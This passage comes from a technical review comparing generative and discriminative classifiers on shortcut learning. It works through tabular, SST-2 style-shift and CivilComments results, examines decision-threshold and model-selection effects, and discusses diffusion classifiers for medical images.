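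Incomplete training is another possible explanation. A network that has learned only the shortcut's relation to the label already scores 90% on validation data with the same correlation. If it needs more than 50 epochs to improve on that score, training stops before it uses the core feature. This stopping rule could hurt MADE more than the MLP, because MADE can keep improving its predictions of the features for a long time without any change in accuracy. Kasa and colleagues don't compare this rule with stopping based on validation likelihood.

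MADE's behavior suggests that its density estimates were poor. A well-fitted model would give the core feature more weight when that feature is more precise, but MADE's accuracy barely changed. Its sensitivity to noise is also hard to explain by the error that irrelevant features unavoidably add. With 64 noise features and 1,000 training examples, the earlier formula, √(4d/n), gives an error of only about 0.5 in the log-odds for the simplified LDA.

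The test with the shortcut removed may measure how the network handles unusual inputs as well as how much it relies on the shortcut. If removal means setting the feature to zero, the input lies halfway between the shortcut's two usual values, where there are few or no training examples. An exact model would assign this value the same low probability under both classes, so it would not affect the prediction. But MADE also uses the shortcut to predict the features that come after it, and an unfamiliar value can distort those predictions differently for each class. Examples with a reversed shortcut would avoid this problem, since they occur in the training data. MADE's low worst-group accuracy on ordinary test data shows that it also performed poorly on these examples.

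The transformer results don't settle these questions, because the generative transformer also used Gaussian outputs and both transformers followed the same stopping procedure. The order of the features might also matter, but nobody has varied it in this setting.

### Movie reviews in two styles

Kasa and colleagues then turned to text, using SST-2, a collection of movie review sentences labeled positive or negative. They had a language model rewrite the sentences as Gen Z slang or mock Shakespeare while keeping the sentiment. Positive sentences usually became slang and negative ones mock Shakespeare. The share of sentences that followed this pattern ranged from 50% to 90%. In the test set, they assigned the styles at random.

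One experiment compared BERT, a discriminative text model with about 110 million parameters, with a generative classifier based on GPT-2, which has about 137 million. The generative classifier had lower worst-group accuracy at every strength of the correlation, and the gap widened as the correlation grew. At 90%, its worst-group accuracy was close to zero and BERT's was about 27%.

Kasa and colleagues say that both models were about 90% accurate overall. With random styles, each combination of style and sentiment makes up roughly a quarter of the test set, so a model that fails completely on one of them can't score much above 75%. The 90% presumably comes from test data that kept the correlation between style and sentiment, where a model that looked only at the style would also score 90%. BERT's 27% shows that it relied heavily on the style as well.

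The classes in SST-2 are close to balanced, so class proportions don't explain the gap. Shortcuts may not explain all of it either, because GPT-2 also trailed BERT at 50%, where style carries no information about sentiment. The widening of the gap is therefore better evidence of shortcut learning than the low accuracy itself. The two models also differ in architecture and pretraining, so Kasa and colleagues treat this experiment as supporting evidence, not as proof that the objective is responsible.

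### Opposite results on CivilComments

Both groups of researchers used CivilComments, so their results conflict directly there. Kasa and colleagues trained BERT and a generative GPT-2 in several sizes, along with two hybrids, which they call "pseudo-generative". One is based on GPT-2, with the label at the end. The other is a masked language model, which learns to fill in hidden words and treats the label as one of them. Their worst-group accuracies were as follows:

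| | 3 million parameters | 30 million | 120 million | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 38.1% | 43.3% | 42.2% | 44.8% |
| Generative GPT-2 | 0.0% | 27.1% | 36.7% | 32.8% |
| Hybrid GPT-2 | 3.8% | 52.9% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| Hybrid masked model | 0.0% | 48.3% | 44.2% | 50.0% |

The two smallest models with zeros in the first column have the same average accuracy, 88.6%, and the same weighted F1 score, 0.833. A model that labeled every input "not toxic" would get those scores, so the zeros are not evidence of shortcut learning. The larger models are more informative, but Kasa and colleagues used a single random seed for their text experiments, so a gap of five or six points between two models is uncertain.

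The hybrid GPT-2 has the same basic design as Li and colleagues' hybrid, and the two generative models also share theirs. The results nevertheless come out in the opposite order:

| | Li and colleagues, average | Li and colleagues, worst group | Kasa and colleagues, average | Kasa and colleagues, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | 91.4% | 35.7% | 91.9% | 42.2% |
| Hybrid | 91.7% | 35.4% | 92.1% | 54.0% |
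| Generative | 79.8% | 61.4% | 90.0% | 36.7% |

The figures for Kasa and colleagues come from their models with 120 million parameters, the largest that they trained from scratch.

The results disagree partly because worst-group accuracy varies so much between set-ups. The two hybrids have nearly the same average accuracy but differ by almost 19 points on the worst group. In Li and colleagues' main benchmark, the discriminative encoder reached 53.3% on the worst group and the autoregressive discriminative model reached 35.7%, a similar gap. Size is unlikely to explain the generative models' results, because Li and colleagues found that larger generative models did better on this data set, and theirs had at most 42 million parameters.

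A better clue is that the average accuracy of Li and colleagues' generative classifier is more than ten points lower than that of Kasa and colleagues' generative classifier, and it labels many more harmless comments as toxic. Both differences would be expected if the two classifiers required different amounts of evidence before answering "toxic".

### The effect of the decision threshold

In CivilComments, harmless comments outnumber toxic ones by 7.8 to 1, so under Bayes' rule a comment should count as toxic only if it is more than 7.8 times as probable under the toxic model as under the harmless one. Li and colleagues include the class shares in their general algorithm, but for text they describe choosing the label with the lowest loss on the text, which leaves the shares out. This lowers the log-odds threshold for "toxic" by log 7.8, or about 2.05.

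A simple example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the logarithm of the ratio p(x|toxic)/p(x|not toxic) follows a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1.8 in each class, centered at 1.62 for toxic comments and at −1.62 for the others. These values are consistent with exact densities, and they produce an average accuracy of 91.4%, like that of Li and colleagues' discriminative model. Leaving out the class shares then has this effect:

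| | Toxic comments | Other comments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| With class shares | 41% | 98% | 91.4% |
| Without class shares | 82% | 82% | 82% |

The features and densities are the same in both rows. Changing the threshold doubles the accuracy on toxic comments and lowers average accuracy by about ten points. Li and colleagues attribute a similar difference to the training objective. If the discriminative model's worst group consists of toxic comments, the threshold could account for the whole gain.

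It could also account for very little. The log-odds of a generative text model add up over many words and can be far larger than in this example, so a shift of 2.05 might change few predictions. One could check this without retraining by adding the same constant to the log-odds of an existing model, but neither group reports such a comparison.

Kasa and colleagues' threshold is not entirely clear either. They say their rule for text assumes equal class shares, but the sum in their formula also includes the probability of the label token, which would make the rule depend on the actual shares.

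Model selection widens the gap between the two groups' results in the same way. Li and colleagues selected models by class-balanced accuracy, which counts both classes equally. Kasa and colleagues selected text models by weighted F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and then weights the classes by their size. On this data set, a classifier with 79.8% average accuracy can't have a weighted F1 above about 0.83, and a classifier that always answers "not toxic" would also score about 0.83. Selecting by weighted F1 would therefore rule out a classifier like the one that Li and colleagues reported. Again, nobody has published results for the same models under both criteria.

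Li and colleagues' benchmarks include a discriminative method that corrects for class imbalance by sampling both classes equally during last-layer retraining. On CivilComments, it reached 58.1% accuracy on the worst group, close to the generative classifier's 61.4%, while keeping an average accuracy of 90.1%. On CelebA, which is also imbalanced because few of the people are blond, it reached 68.9% on the worst group, against 69.4% for the generative classifier. On both datasets, this method achieves most of the generative classifier's improvement over ordinary training.

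But class imbalance can't explain the result on Waterbirds. The balanced method reached only 31.6% there, while the generative classifier reached 79.4% and was also more accurate on average, at 96.8% against 90.8%. Changing the threshold alone would normally improve one of these figures at the expense of the other. Waterbirds is therefore better evidence for generative classifiers than CivilComments, although the models compared, a diffusion model and ResNets, differ in more than their objective.

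### Other evidence from text and medical images

An earlier study by some of the same researchers also conflicts with Li and colleagues' findings, but it tested random damage to text rather than shortcuts. In *Generative or Discriminative? Revisiting Text Classification in the Era of Transformers*, Kasa, Roychowdhury and colleagues (2025) dropped or replaced words in the inputs of several kinds of classifier. With full training sets, autoregressive generative classifiers had lower weighted F1 than discriminative encoders and were more sensitive to the damage. A generative diffusion model for text was the most robust in nearly every case, probably because it learns by recovering text from damaged inputs. Results for autoregressive models may therefore not apply to diffusion models, which Li and colleagues used for all their image benchmarks.

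*Deep generative classification of blood cell morphology* presents CytoDiffusion, a diffusion classifier for blood cells. The researchers trained it on 32,619 images. To show that it had learned the shapes of cells and not artifacts of the images, they asked ten expert hematologists to tell its generated images from real ones, which the experts could not reliably do. This is good evidence that the model represents the cells in detail, but it doesn't show which of those details determine the diagnosis.

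Synthetic images allow a stricter test because researchers can decide which changes represent a disease and which represent a shortcut. Stanley, Forkert and Wilms used synthetic brain images in an initial investigation published in 2025, *Does a Diffusion-Based Generative Classifier Avoid Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis?* Kasa and colleagues cite it as one source of the growing belief that generative classifiers are less prone to shortcuts. They also count it among the mostly image-based studies that, in their view, generally lack comparisons between models with matched capacity and training. Their own paper appears to be the only one from 2026 to make such a matched comparison on shortcuts, and it uses tabular data rather than images.
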